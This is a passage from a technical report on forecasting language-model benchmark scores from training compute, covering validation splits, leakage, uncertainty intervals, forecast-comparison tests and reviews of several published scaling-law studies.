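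Putting the target's actual loss into the sigmoid separates the second step's error from the first's. For the 7B model on ARC-Challenge, the forecast was 7.6% too low with the actual loss and 16.9% too low with the forecast loss, so both steps erred in the same direction. On Social IQa, the second step alone gave a score 4.7% too high, but the first step overestimated the loss, which left the combined forecast 2.0% too low. A two-step fit can therefore give a good final forecast because its two errors happen to cancel.

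Calculated from the scores in the table, the out-of-sample R squared against the test mean is 0.87 on MMLU and negative on all the other tasks. The negative values mostly reflect how close the two targets' scores are, with a difference of less than 3 points. The training mean would be a fairer reference, but calculating it requires the final scores of the 16 ladder models on each task.

Apple's results are evidence against the two-step approach, but they aren't conclusive. The ladder study's team found that skipping the loss step made forecasts worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, although it helped on some other tasks. Krajewski and colleagues used a different one-step curve and extended it less than a tenth as far. Their case for the direct method is strongest for tests such as coding problems, where a forecaster can't easily tell which loss to use as the intermediate step. They also showed that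 a direct law can handle overtraining. Their law had separate terms for model size and training tokens, with only four fitted coefficients in all, and its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs that were either larger than the rest or trained on 160 tokens per model parameter.

### Why a single recipe is the best case

These experiments remove most of the problems described in the previous section, because the team knows each model's compute exactly, scores every model in the same way and trains them all on the same mixture of data. Forecasts across companies and years face the same uncertainty about the shape of the curve, as well as variation in everything the experiments hold fixed, so their errors should usually be larger over the same distance of extrapolation.

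Changing only the training data can break a trend. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of web text. Scores on eight general benchmarks still followed the power law, but the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics. A curve fitted to the original models would have badly overestimated the code and mathematics scores, even with the correct compute figures.

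GSM8K allows a rough comparison between teams. Schaeffer and colleagues' fitted curve for a single attempt by Pythia models has an E₀ of about 2, which implies a ceiling of e⁻², or about 14%. Apple's held-out models took similar amounts of compute to the largest Pythia model, and the errors Apple published imply an average score of about 58%. The teams tested their models differently, but that is unlikely to explain most of a gap of more than 40 points. Apple's training mixture included a dataset of worked mathematics, which probably matters much more. The 14% ceiling reflects Pythia's training, and a forecaster who treated it as a limit of the benchmark would have predicted far too low a score for Apple's models.

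Differences between commercial models can matter just as much. Mertens and colleagues report a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models from the same developer, equivalent to 1.6 orders of magnitude of compute. At 12 points per order of magnitude, that is about 19 points, several times the average error in any of the controlled tests that report errors in points. Gadre and colleagues also note that David Owen's 2024 study of many open models did not control for differences in architecture, training code, optimisation or data.

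Bryant and Liu likewise treat each fitted law as valid only for one architecture, data distribution and training recipe. Krajewski and colleagues studied models straight from pretraining, and note that later stages such as instruction tuning can change how scores depend on compute.

This limit applies to accuracy measured in points. A collection of public models may cover a much wider range of scores than Apple's held-out runs, so a forecast across companies could have larger errors than Apple's and still get a higher R squared.

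## Holding out later models and measuring uncertainty

An out-of-sample R squared depends heavily on which models the forecaster holds out. The controlled experiments in the previous section held out a team's largest runs. Public models also differ in developer and release date, so they can be split in several ways, and the simplest split makes the forecasts look most accurate.

### Four ways to split the data

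| Split | Held-out models | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random share of all models | Can the curve fill gaps between models it was fitted to? |
| By family | Every model from some developers or base models | Does the curve carry over to a new developer or base model? |
| By compute | The largest training runs | Can cheap models predict expensive ones? |
| By release date | Every model released after a cutoff | Could someone at the cutoff have predicted what came next? |

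A random split doesn't test forecasting, because most held-out models have closely related models in the data used to fit the curve, including some that came out later or used more compute. The curve therefore already reflects how far scores rose, which a forecaster would have to predict.

Ecologists have the same problem, because observations from nearby places, nearby years or the same herd tend to be similar. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, found that random splits made predictions look more accurate than they were. In one of their examples, a model predicts the size of an antelope population from rainfall. Other influences on the population also change gradually, so the model can wrongly attribute their effects to rainfall. A random split won't expose the mistake because the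 held-out years contain the same mixture of influences.

Training compute has likewise grown as training methods have improved. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute by itself adds 12 points to a score, and better methods add 6 points a year. If compute grows 4.3-fold a year, a curve fitted to the leading models will rise by about 21.5 points per tenfold increase. That curve would do well on a random split, but if developers stopped increasing compute, it would predict no further progress while scores kept rising by 6 points a year.

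Splitting by date avoids this only if the forecaster keeps the periods in order. *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) describes a common method that holds out each block of time in turn and fits the model to all the others. Applied to AI models, this method would use 2025 releases to "predict" 2024 releases. Forward validation instead fits only to earlier blocks.

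Later models also tend to be larger, so a large error on a date split could mean that the curve extrapolates badly to more compute or that the relation between compute and scores has changed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) isolated the change over time by testing only within the range of compute that the earlier and later models shared. This design can show whether the relation is stable, but not whether a curve extends to larger training runs.

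### Ye and colleagues' test on BIG-bench

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, showed how much the split between training and test data matters. They collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large set of tasks contributed by researchers. The results covered 51 models from six families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They trained a small neural network to predict each score from the model's family and number of parameters, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The network did not use training compute as an input.

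| Held-out results | Out-of-sample R squared | RMSE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random results | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| All of a model's results on a task | 0.93 | 6.2 |
| A whole family's results on a task, for one number of examples | 0.94 | 5.6 |
| A whole family's results on a task | 0.89 | 7.4 |
| Several families' results on a third of the tasks | 0.86 | 8.4 |
| Everything from the largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 13.1 |
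| Everything from the largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 27.1 |

With the random split, the network might predict a model's score on a task with two examples in the prompt after training on that model's scores on the same task with one and three. Even in the fifth row, its training data included scores for the held-out families on other tasks and for other families on the held-out tasks. Ye and colleagues describe these settings as interpolation. Only the last two rows require extrapolation to a larger model, and for PaLM the typical error was nearly as large as the spread of the scores. In both rows, the remaining data included Google models released after GPT-3 and PaLM, so neither is a true back-test.

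All of these values use the test mean as the reference and combine many tasks, so differences in task difficulty inflate them. A baseline that adds a model effect and a task effect already had an R squared of 0.71 on the random split. Measured against that baseline, the network's R squared would be about 0.83 on the random split and 0.63 in the fifth row.

### The expanding window

A forecaster can test a trend on later models from several starting dates by using an expanding window:

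1. Sort the models by release date and divide them into periods.
2. Fit the curve to the first period and calculate the mean score of its models.
3. Predict every score in the second period with both the curve and the mean, and record the squared errors.
4. Add the second period to the training data, refit the curve and recalculate the mean.
5. Predict the third period, and continue in the same way until the last one.
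6. Add up each forecast's squared errors over all the test periods, then calculate R squared once from the totals.

With a single cutoff, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor method beat a better one (Svetunkov, 2025, *Rolling Origin*). Using several cutoffs reduces this risk, but the results are not independent, because each fit reuses the AI models from earlier fits.

Some forecasters instead drop old data. Zhang and colleagues divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods and predicted each period using only the period before it. This adapts faster if the relation between compute and scores is changing, but it leaves fewer models to fit the trend to. An expanding window is usually better when models are scarce.

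Errors should be reported separately for near and distant forecasts, since forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, Thomas and colleagues used a model's earlier score to predict its score on next month's problems. They found that the error more than doubled when the earlier score was twelve months old instead of one.

### Leaks from the future

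A back-test is misleading if the forecast uses information from after the cutoff. Ye and colleagues measured the effect of one such leak by setting aside a tenth of the held-out PaLM results. When they used this tenth only to choose the network's settings and when to stop training, R squared on the rest rose from 0.15 to 0.57. When they added it to the training data instead, R squared rose to 0.68.

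A capability index can leak information from later models into a compute-based forecast, and this is easy to miss. Indices like the one Ho and colleagues built estimate model ability and benchmark difficulty together from all the scores, so adding new models changes the values for old ones. To avoid this, a forecaster can build the index using only scores available at the cutoff, then hold the benchmark difficulties fixed when placing later models on the scale.

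Using compute estimates that outsiders revised after a model's release leaks later information into some tests but not others. A forecaster testing how closely scores follow known compute should use the best current estimates, provided they weren't derived from the scores. To test what someone could have predicted in 2024, however, the forecaster should take the training data from a copy of the database saved that year.

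Choosing a curve after seeing the test models can make almost any trend look successful. A forecaster who tried all four curves in the previous section's example and published only the best would report an R squared of 0.99 against the test mean, even though the worst got −2.41. Choosing between curves with an expanding window inside the training data is safer.

Selecting benchmarks because they show a trend has a similar effect if the selection uses later scores. Small samples produce many trends by chance. With four models and normally distributed scores unrelated to compute, the correlation between score and compute is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1, so one benchmark in ten will have a correlation above 0.8. Selecting on early scores alone is legitimate, but the result applies only to benchmarks that pass the same filter.

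### Why the effective sample is small

A model released after the cutoff may not be independent of the models released before it. For example, it may be a fine-tuned version of an old language model, in which case its pretraining compute and much of its ability date from before the cutoff. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) describes a related problem with pretrained forecasting models. It tested them on data that did not exist when they were trained, which ruled out memorisation, but they still had their largest advantage in a domain that made up much of one model's training data.

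The leaderboard data used by Zhang and colleagues contain many such versions. For each period, Zhang and colleagues list the base models that had at least ten derived models. The list for the period up to June 2024 covers 436 derived models built on ten bases, 299 of them on Llama 3-8B or Mistral 7B. The list for early 2025 covers 1,115 derived models, of which at least 990 (89%) use a base that was also listed for the previous quarter.

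Models with the same base share a pretraining compute figure, so those 436 models provide only ten distinct compute values. This matters less for Zhang and colleagues, who estimate the best scores developers can reach from a given base, than for someone estimating the slope of a compute trend. When they tested more recent releases on competition mathematics, they plotted models built on old bases separately from new families, which is good practice for any date split.

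A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much information such a dataset contains:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of models, m is the number per family and ρ is the correlation between the forecast errors of two models in the same family. If 100 models come from five families of 20 and ρ is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 9.5 independent models. Adding more versions to the same five families cannot raise that number above ten. Frontier models have fewer near-copies, but there may be only a handful of them.

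### An interval for R squared

Hawinkel and colleagues derive an approximate standard error for out-of-sample R squared. If M is the forecast's mean squared error, T is the reference's and r is M/T, it is

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\text{Var}(M) + r^2\,\text{Var}(T) - 2r\,\text{Cov}(M, T)}$$

The covariance is usually positive because both errors depend on the same scores, so ignoring it generally makes the standard error too large. The formula assumes independent observations and an approximately normal estimate, but sets of AI models often violate both assumptions. The usual intervals for cross-validation error estimates are also too narrow on average, as *Cross-validation* (2021) shows.

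The cluster bootstrap deals with related models more directly by resampling whole families. The forecaster draws families at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. The new set includes every model from each drawn family, and a family drawn twice counts twice. The forecaster calculates R squared for this set and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

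In this invented example, a trend line and a flat mean of 40 predict six later models from four families.

| Model | Actual score | Trend line | Line's squared error | Flat mean's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 52 | 48 | 16 | 144 |
| A2 | 58 | 60 | 4 | 324 |
| B1 | 45 | 51 | 36 | 25 |
| B2 | 50 | 57 | 49 | 100 |
| C1 | 42 | 72 | 900 | 4 |
| D1 | 55 | 58 | 9 | 225 |
| Total | | | 1,014 | 822 |

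R squared is 1 − 1,014/822, or −0.23, so the line did worse than the flat mean. Without C1, it would be 1 − 114/818, or 0.86. C1's developer may have used its compute badly, or the compute figure may be wrong. If the figure is ten times too high and the line rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, correcting the figure lowers the prediction for C1 to 60 and raises R squared to 0.47.

With four families there are only 256 possible draws, so R squared is easy to calculate for all of them. The middle 95% of the values run from −10.4 to 0.96, and 43% are positive. The lower end is so low because some draws contain C1 three times, and the flat mean predicted C1 almost perfectly. The standard-error formula, applied to whole families, gives a standard error of about 1.5. A normal interval based on it would run from −3.2 to 2.8, even though R squared can't exceed 1.

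No method can give a precise interval from four families. Leaving out one family at a time is a useful check and easier to understand. Here, R squared ranges from −1.81 without family A to 0.86 without family C. The intervals above also treat the trend line as fixed. To include uncertainty in the fit, the forecaster should also resample the training families and refit the line for each draw.

### Testing against a simpler forecast

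Economists often use the Diebold–Mariano test to judge whether one forecast is more accurate than another. For each held-out model, the analyst takes the difference in squared error:

$$d_i = (y_i - b_i)^2 - (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

Here y is the actual score, b the simpler forecast and ŷ the trend line's prediction. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\left(\hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat{\gamma}_k\right)/n}}$$

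γ₀ is the variance of the differences, h is the number of steps ahead, and the other γ terms are covariances between differences k steps apart. They allow for the fact that overlapping forecasts tend to share errors. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) describes the usual correction for small samples, which multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

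and compares it with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For forecasts one step ahead, this is the same as an ordinary t-test on the differences.

The statistic always has the same sign as R squared measured against the simpler forecast. In the example it is −0.18 with all six models and 2.40 without C1. The second value exceeds 2.13, the one-sided 5% threshold for five models, but that test treats the two models in each of families A and B as independent. With one total per family, the statistic without C1 is 1.99 and the threshold is 2.92, so the line's advantage is not significant.

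Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that, for forecasts several steps ahead in small samples, the estimated variance is often negative, so the statistic can't be calculated. With two-step forecasts, this happens whenever the estimated correlation between neighbouring differences is below −0.5. AI models also come out at irregular intervals, so it isn't obvious what counts as a step.

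Comparing a trend line with the flat mean is also complicated because the flat mean is itself a trend line with a slope of zero. If compute has no effect, the two forecasts become almost identical as the training data grow. The average difference and its standard error then both shrink towards zero, so the usual theory for the test no longer holds. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020) says this problem affects all existing methods of comparing such nested models when the forecaster keeps refitting them as data arrive.

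Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, propose an adjustment. If the true slope is zero, the fitted slope is pure noise, so the trend line should have a larger error than the mean. Their test compensates by adding the squared gap between the two forecasts to each difference:

$$f_i = (y_i - b_i)^2 - (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + (b_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 = 2\,(y_i - b_i)(\hat{y}_i - b_i)$$

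The right-hand side shows that f is positive whenever the actual score and the trend line's prediction are on the same side of the flat mean. This holds for all six models in the example, and the t-statistic is 3.4, or 3.1 when f is totaled within each family. The Clark–West test therefore clearly rejects a zero slope, even though the line's R squared is −0.23.

These results are compatible because the Clark–West test checks whether compute, or something that rises with it, helps predict scores, while R squared measures whether this particular line was more accurate than the mean. R squared is more useful to someone who plans to use the line, because almost any upward forecast will pass the Clark–West test when scores are rising. The Diebold–Mariano test is better suited to comparing the line with the last-score forecast, which isn't a special case of a fitted line. With few independent families,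 neither test can reliably detect a real advantage, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is none.

### Registering a forecast in advance

Forecasters preregister a forecast by publishing it before the models it covers come out. This prevents most of the leaks described above, because the later scores don't exist yet. In a back-test, even a careful forecaster already knows roughly what happened and may prefer a curve that fits it. Publishing in advance also makes it harder to quietly drop a forecast that turns out badly. Ruan and colleagues preregistered forecasts from their scaling laws, and the next section covers how accurate they were.

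A useful registration includes the fitted coefficients, the reference forecast and the scoring date. It also needs to state which later models count and how evaluators will test them, so that the forecaster can't choose favourable models or prompt settings afterwards.

Training compute is the hardest part to settle in advance, since many developers never disclose it. The forecaster can register a formula that gives a score for any amount of compute, but should also name who will supply the compute figures and say how the test will treat models that lack them. Excluding those models may leave mostly open models in the test. The forecaster could instead predict compute as well, which tests the whole prediction but makes it harder to tell why it failed.

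Preregistration doesn't make the sample larger, so three releases from one model family are weak evidence even if the forecaster predicted them a year ahead. Preregistration is also slow, while a back-test can cover many cutoffs in an afternoon. It therefore makes sense to develop a method with back-tests and confirm it with preregistered forecasts.

### What to report

A report of out-of-sample R squared should state:

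- the reference forecast and the scores it is based on
- the type of split, the cutoff dates and how far the held-out models' compute extends beyond the fitted range
- the number of held-out models, base models and families
- the source and date of the compute figures and scores, and the rule for excluding models
- which curves and benchmarks the forecaster tried, and whether they chose between them before seeing the test scores
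- the errors in points, for each benchmark and overall
- an interval based on whole families, and the R squared without the most influential family

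## Results on public models released later

Forecasts that cover many developers have usually beaten a flat forecast, but by a modest margin. No published test reports an out-of-sample R squared for later models against the mean of earlier scores. Zhang and colleagues come closest, comparing a compute-based curve with a constant. The curve had 21% lower loss on models released in the following quarter. The scores in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) are detailed enough to estimate R squared for a second test, at somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4.

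### From GPT-3 to PaLM

One of the earliest forecasts of this kind is Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, from December 2020. OpenAI had published scores for eight sizes of GPT-3 on benchmarks in 11 categories. All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, more than was efficient, so Finnveden fitted the scores to pretraining loss rather than directly to size or compute. He then used a scaling law to estimate how many parameters and tokens a model would need to reach a lower loss.

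He rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero and his estimate of the maximum as one. He couldn't tell from the data where the curves would start to flatten, so he fitted both straight lines and sigmoids. He thought the sigmoids gave a more sensible central estimate, and one more likely to be too low than too high.

The first check came with PaLM, a Google model that Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, announced in April 2022. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. That is eight times as much as the largest GPT-3. Finnveden (2022), in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, compared its scores with the sigmoids he had fitted to the GPT-3 models alone:

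- SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, was above the trend.
- Common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on the trend.
- Sentence completion, factual questions and Winograd tasks, which ask what a pronoun refers to, were below it.

The average was right on the trend, but Finnveden considered this weak evidence because the weighting of the benchmarks was arbitrary. He also noted that training methods had probably improved in the two years since GPT-3. A model that only matches the old trend despite such improvements has arguably done worse than the trend implied. PaLM's position on the chart was also uncertain, because Google hadn't published the model's loss and Finnveden had to infer it from the model's size and training data.

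This was a real forecast, published 16 months before the model it was tested on. But Finnveden gave no error figures and no baseline, so the check doesn't show how much better the curves did than a flat mean. The extrapolation was also fairly short, covering an eightfold increase in compute, about the same as in Apple's controlled experiments.

### Capability scores and raw compute

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to allow for large differences in how much developers get out of their compute. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. They then reduced these to three capability scores using principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the variation. Together, the three explain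 about 97% of the variance, and the first alone explains nearly 80%.

Their model has two parts:

$$\ln\frac{Y}{1-Y} = \beta^{\top} S + \alpha, \qquad S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

Y is accuracy on the predicted task, S is the set of capability scores and C is training compute. β and α are the same for every model, while θ and ν depend on the model family f. Capability therefore rises steadily with log compute within a family, but the same compute produces different levels of capability in different families. Within families, the in-sample R squared between log compute and the first capability score was above 0.9.

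One of the fitted laws, for a task that involves unscrambling words, shows why this matters:

$$\ln\frac{Y}{1-Y} = 2.00 \log_{10}\bar{C} - 6.11$$

Here C̄ is the compute, in units of 10²¹ FLOP, that a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model's capability. For Llama 2-7B it is about 84, which gives a predicted accuracy of 9%. For Llama 2-70B it is about 840, which gives 43%. BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train. From that figure, the formula would predict 28%. But BLOOM's benchmark scores match those of a Llama 2 model trained with only about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which gives about 5%.

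To test the approach, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the other 30. The largest of these, Llama 3-70B, used 75 times the cutoff compute. The capability scores accurately predicted the stronger models' performance on four tasks that other researchers had described as emergent, meaning that ability seemed to appear suddenly at some scale. Curves fitted to raw compute had much larger mean squared errors, and curves fitted to model size did even worse.

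The advantage didn't depend on one choice of cutoff. When the team varied the share of models held out from 60% to 5%, the capability scores had much lower overall error than compute in seven of eight tests on emergent tasks. For the two arithmetic tasks in the main results, however, the team lowered the compute cutoff to a quarter of its usual value because the usual one made prediction trivial. This was a reasonable way to make the test harder, but it means the team chose the cutoff after looking at the data.

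The 30 held-out models were stronger than the other 47 but not necessarily newer. The test set included BLOOM, which came out more than a year before Phi-2, a model in the training set. The preregistered forecasts are a better test of how well the method predicts later models. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024, then applied them to 20 models from eight families released over the next four months. The largest was Llama 3.1-405B, with about 450 times the compute of the original cutoff.

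The forecasts held up well on the emergent tasks. On GSM8K, they were reasonable for models prompted to reason step by step and "a bit off" for models that answered directly, though still better than forecasts from compute. The team also fitted new curves, which they hadn't registered in advance, for GPQA, MATH and BBH (hard tasks taken from BIG-bench), and again found that the capability scores extrapolated better than compute.

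Getting a capability score requires testing the new model on other benchmarks first, so nobody could have made these predictions before the models existed. The results show that benchmark scores predict each other well, which is useful for estimating results on an expensive test from cheaper ones. A developer planning a training run knows only the compute, so raw compute is the relevant predictor, and it did worse in almost every comparison.

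Restricting the data to one family doesn't reliably fix this. The team found that forecasts from compute within a family usually needed at least five models, and even then the results varied. For both the Qwen1.5 and OPT families, the forecast was accurate on one task and poor on another.

Ruan and colleagues chose not to report R squared because estimating the variance of a small test set adds noise. That is a fair reason, but they also didn't report the error of a constant forecast. So their results show that compute is a worse predictor than capability scores, but not whether it beats a flat mean.

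### Six routes to a benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues predicted the capability score itself, so their method could be used for real forecasts. They used 38 open models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MATH Level 5, IFEval (following instructions) and MuSR (multistep reasoning).

Each of their six methods starts from either release date or training compute adjusted for overtraining. The direct methods fit a sigmoid from that input to the benchmark score. The others first predict general capability with a straight line, then convert it to a score with a sigmoid. They measure capability either by PC-1, the first principal component of the benchmark scores, or by the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer.

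For the back-test, they sorted the models by release date into four roughly equal groups and used an expanding window. They counted errors only on frontier models. The table gives the average RMSE in percentage points.

| Route | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

These differences would have been hard to predict from the in-sample results. The linear fits from compute or date to PC-1 or Elo all had an R squared above 0.91 on frontier models, but the route from compute through Elo had more than twice the error of the best route.

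Release date looks like the better predictor here, but the two columns cover different models. A model is on the date frontier if no earlier model beats it, and on the compute frontier if no model with less compute beats it. Llama 3.2-3B, for example, is on the compute frontier for IFEval because its score of 74% is high for its size. It isn't on the date frontier because Llama 3.1-70B had already scored 87%. The compute routes therefore had to predict scores for small, unusually efficient models that aren't on the date frontier.

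Each group also has very few frontier models, and some test windows lasted only about two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that their results provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

### Estimating R squared from the errors

R squared depends on the spread of the held-out scores as well as on these errors, and that spread differs widely between the benchmarks. Across the 38 models, the standard deviation is about 12 points on MMLU-Pro and 4 on GPQA. An RMSE of 10 points would therefore give an R squared against the mean of those scores of 0.31 on MMLU-Pro and −5.25 on GPQA, a difference that an average over six benchmarks hides.

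In a second test, Pimpale and colleagues used a sigmoid fitted to a single variable to predict the scores of all the later models, not only those on the frontier. They list every model's scores, rounded to the nearest point, so the flat mean's error on the same task can be roughly estimated by sorting the models by date into groups of 11, 9, 9 and 9 and predicting each group from the average of all earlier models.

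The flat mean has an RMSE of about 13.0 points if we pool all the squared errors, or 11.0 if we average the separate RMSEs for each group and benchmark. The paper's description of its averages fits either method, so the table shows both.

| Predictor | RMSE (points) | R squared against the flat mean, errors pooled | Same, RMSEs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC-1 | 6.8 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Elo | 8.0 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
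| Training compute | 10.2 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Release date | 14.6 | −0.26 | −0.77 |

Compute beats the flat mean in both columns, though only narrowly in the last. These values are approximate because the exact groups may have differed, and 27 held-out models are too few for a precise estimate. They are roughly similar to the 32% of variation that compute explains in-sample in Mertens and colleagues' much larger dataset. PC-1 and Elo do better, but this test used each model's known PC-1 or Elo, so neither result is a forecast from information available before release.

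Some of the remaining error could not have been predicted from compute or date. Qwen2.5-72B is recorded as scoring 1% on MATH Level 5, while its predecessor, Qwen2-72B, scored 38%. A drop that large almost certainly reflects a problem with reading the model's answers.

### When date beats compute

Whether compute or release date predicts scores better depends on the models being forecast. Developers release small and large models at the same time, so release date doesn't distinguish them. Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-72B, for example, came out within days of each other but scored 17% and 56% on MMLU-Pro. A curve that rises with time will overestimate the small model's score, which helps explain why date-based forecasts did worse than the flat mean on the full set.

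Release date has some advantages over compute for predicting the scores of frontier models. The leading models in a given month tend to be large, so differences in size matter less. Date also reflects improvements in training methods that compute doesn't measure. It is always known, too, which is why Pimpale and colleagues used only date to forecast future frontier models.

The flat mean is a very weak baseline for the date frontier. By the same rough calculation, its RMSE is about 20 points, so R squared would be about 0.6 for the direct route from date and 0.8 for the route through PC-1. A last-score forecast, based on the best score in the earlier groups, is much harder to beat. Averaging the RMSEs puts its error at about 6 points and pooling the errors puts it at about 10, compared with 8.2 for the best route.

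It isn't clear that any of the date routes beats the last-score forecast over these short windows. The comparison rests on 23 scores from 11 models, and two large jumps, Llama 3-70B on IFEval and Qwen2-72B on MATH Level 5, account for most of the last-score forecast's squared error. Over a longer period, scores would have more time to rise, so the last-score forecast should become easier to beat.

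### Forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues also published longer-range forecasts, about a year ahead, for three benchmarks of AI agents, using the route from date through Elo. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix, Cybench of tasks from hacking competitions, and RE-Bench of open-ended machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

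The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 are 54% for models run with a simple scaffold and 87% for models with the best available scaffold. Epoch AI's review of a separate forecasting survey gives the best scores at the end of 2024 and 2025.

| Benchmark | Best score, end of 2024 | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 80.9% |
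| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The 87% forecast was 6 points too high. The 54% forecast can't be checked against the same outcome because it was for the team's own scaffold, which limited each attempt to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that scaffold scored about 33% when the best public one scored 62%, so leaderboard scores are a poor guide to what it would have scored.

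The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low. The RE-Bench forecast was also far too low. The team expected agents to reach a score of 1 around December 2026, but the agents passed it about a year earlier. That date was inside the 95% interval, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be of much use. The RE-Bench outcome is less certain than the others because it covers only five of the seven tasks.

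All three forecasts beat a forecast of no change from the last score, missing by 6 points instead of 9 on SWE-bench Verified, 16 instead of 47 on Cybench, and 0.40 instead of 0.52 on RE-Bench. The SWE-bench comparison depends on counting o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released. Without o3, the best score at the end of 2024 was 55%, and the no-change forecast would have missed by 26 points.

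The 421 survey participants did about as well as the trend on two of the benchmarks and much better on the third. Their median forecasts were 88% for SWE-bench Verified, 62% for Cybench and 1.1 for RE-Bench. Many of them knew that reasoning models were improving quickly, whereas the trend came mostly from models released before reasoning models. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their own forecasts might be too low for this reason.

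These results support extrapolating capability over a year, but they aren't evidence for compute as a predictor, since the forecasts used only dates and Elo ratings. The three outcomes also come from the same year and were driven by many of the same models, so they count as fewer than three independent tests.

### A constant that ignores compute

The study by Zhang and colleagues is much larger and the only one with its own flat baseline. It covers thousands of open models from the same leaderboard, most of them fine-tuned versions of other models, and uses the same six benchmarks.

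The study's four release periods end in June, September and December 2024 and March 2025. A curve fitted to one period is tested on the next, which gives three tests.

The curve estimates the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute fall at or below, rather than a typical score. The researchers preferred it to the highest score because a single odd model can set a record. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, while the next best version scored 36%.

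Their main curve is a rising sigmoid with a fitted floor and ceiling. They compared it with a constant, which gives the same 0.98 quantile at every level of compute; a step function, which has a separate constant for each range of compute; and an I-spline, which is a more flexible rising curve.

Squared error would pull such a curve towards the average, so they used pinball loss, which penalises errors in one direction more than the other. If y is the actual score and q is the curve's value for that model, the loss for a 0.98 quantile is

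$$\rho = \begin{cases} 0.98\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ 0.02\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

A model 20 points above the curve adds 0.196 to the total loss, while one 20 points below adds 0.004. The loss is lowest when about 2% of models lie above the curve. The researchers used a slightly smoothed version of this formula.

The second measure is calibration error. For each range of compute, it is the gap between 98% and the share of models that fall at or below the curve. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks and three tests.

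| Curve | Loss, period used for fitting | Loss, next period | Calibration error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00535 | 0.00623 | 3.6% |
| Step function | 0.00401 | 0.00500 | 2.8% |
| I-spline | 0.00400 | 0.00492 | 2.4% |
| Sigmoid | 0.00408 | 0.00493 | 2.2% |

On models released the next quarter, the sigmoid's loss was 21% lower than the constant's, only slightly less than its 24% advantage in the period used for fitting. The step function did nearly as well, with a loss 20% lower than the constant's. Most of the improvement therefore comes from knowing roughly how much compute a model used, and these results provide little evidence about the exact shape of the curve.

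One minus the ratio of the two losses is 0.21. This is calculated like an out-of-sample R squared but shouldn't be read as one. Pinball loss doesn't square the errors, and if every error were 21% smaller, R squared would be 0.37. Pinball loss also can't get close to zero here, because most models score well below the best for their compute, and each adds a little to the total even if the curve is perfect. The 21% may therefore understate the share of avoidable error that compute removes.

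The calibration results are weaker evidence than they look. At most 100% of models can fall below a curve, so a curve that is far too high can't have an error above 2 points. A forecaster who predicted 100% for every model on every benchmark would have a calibration error of 2.0%, lower than the sigmoid's 2.2%. Pinball loss penalizes this forecast more heavily. If models averaged 40%, its loss would be about 0.012, roughly twice the constant's.

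### What the test covers

Zhang and colleagues tested only the range of compute that neighbouring periods shared, so the 21% may not hold for larger training runs. The many new versions of old base models also made the next quarter easier to predict.

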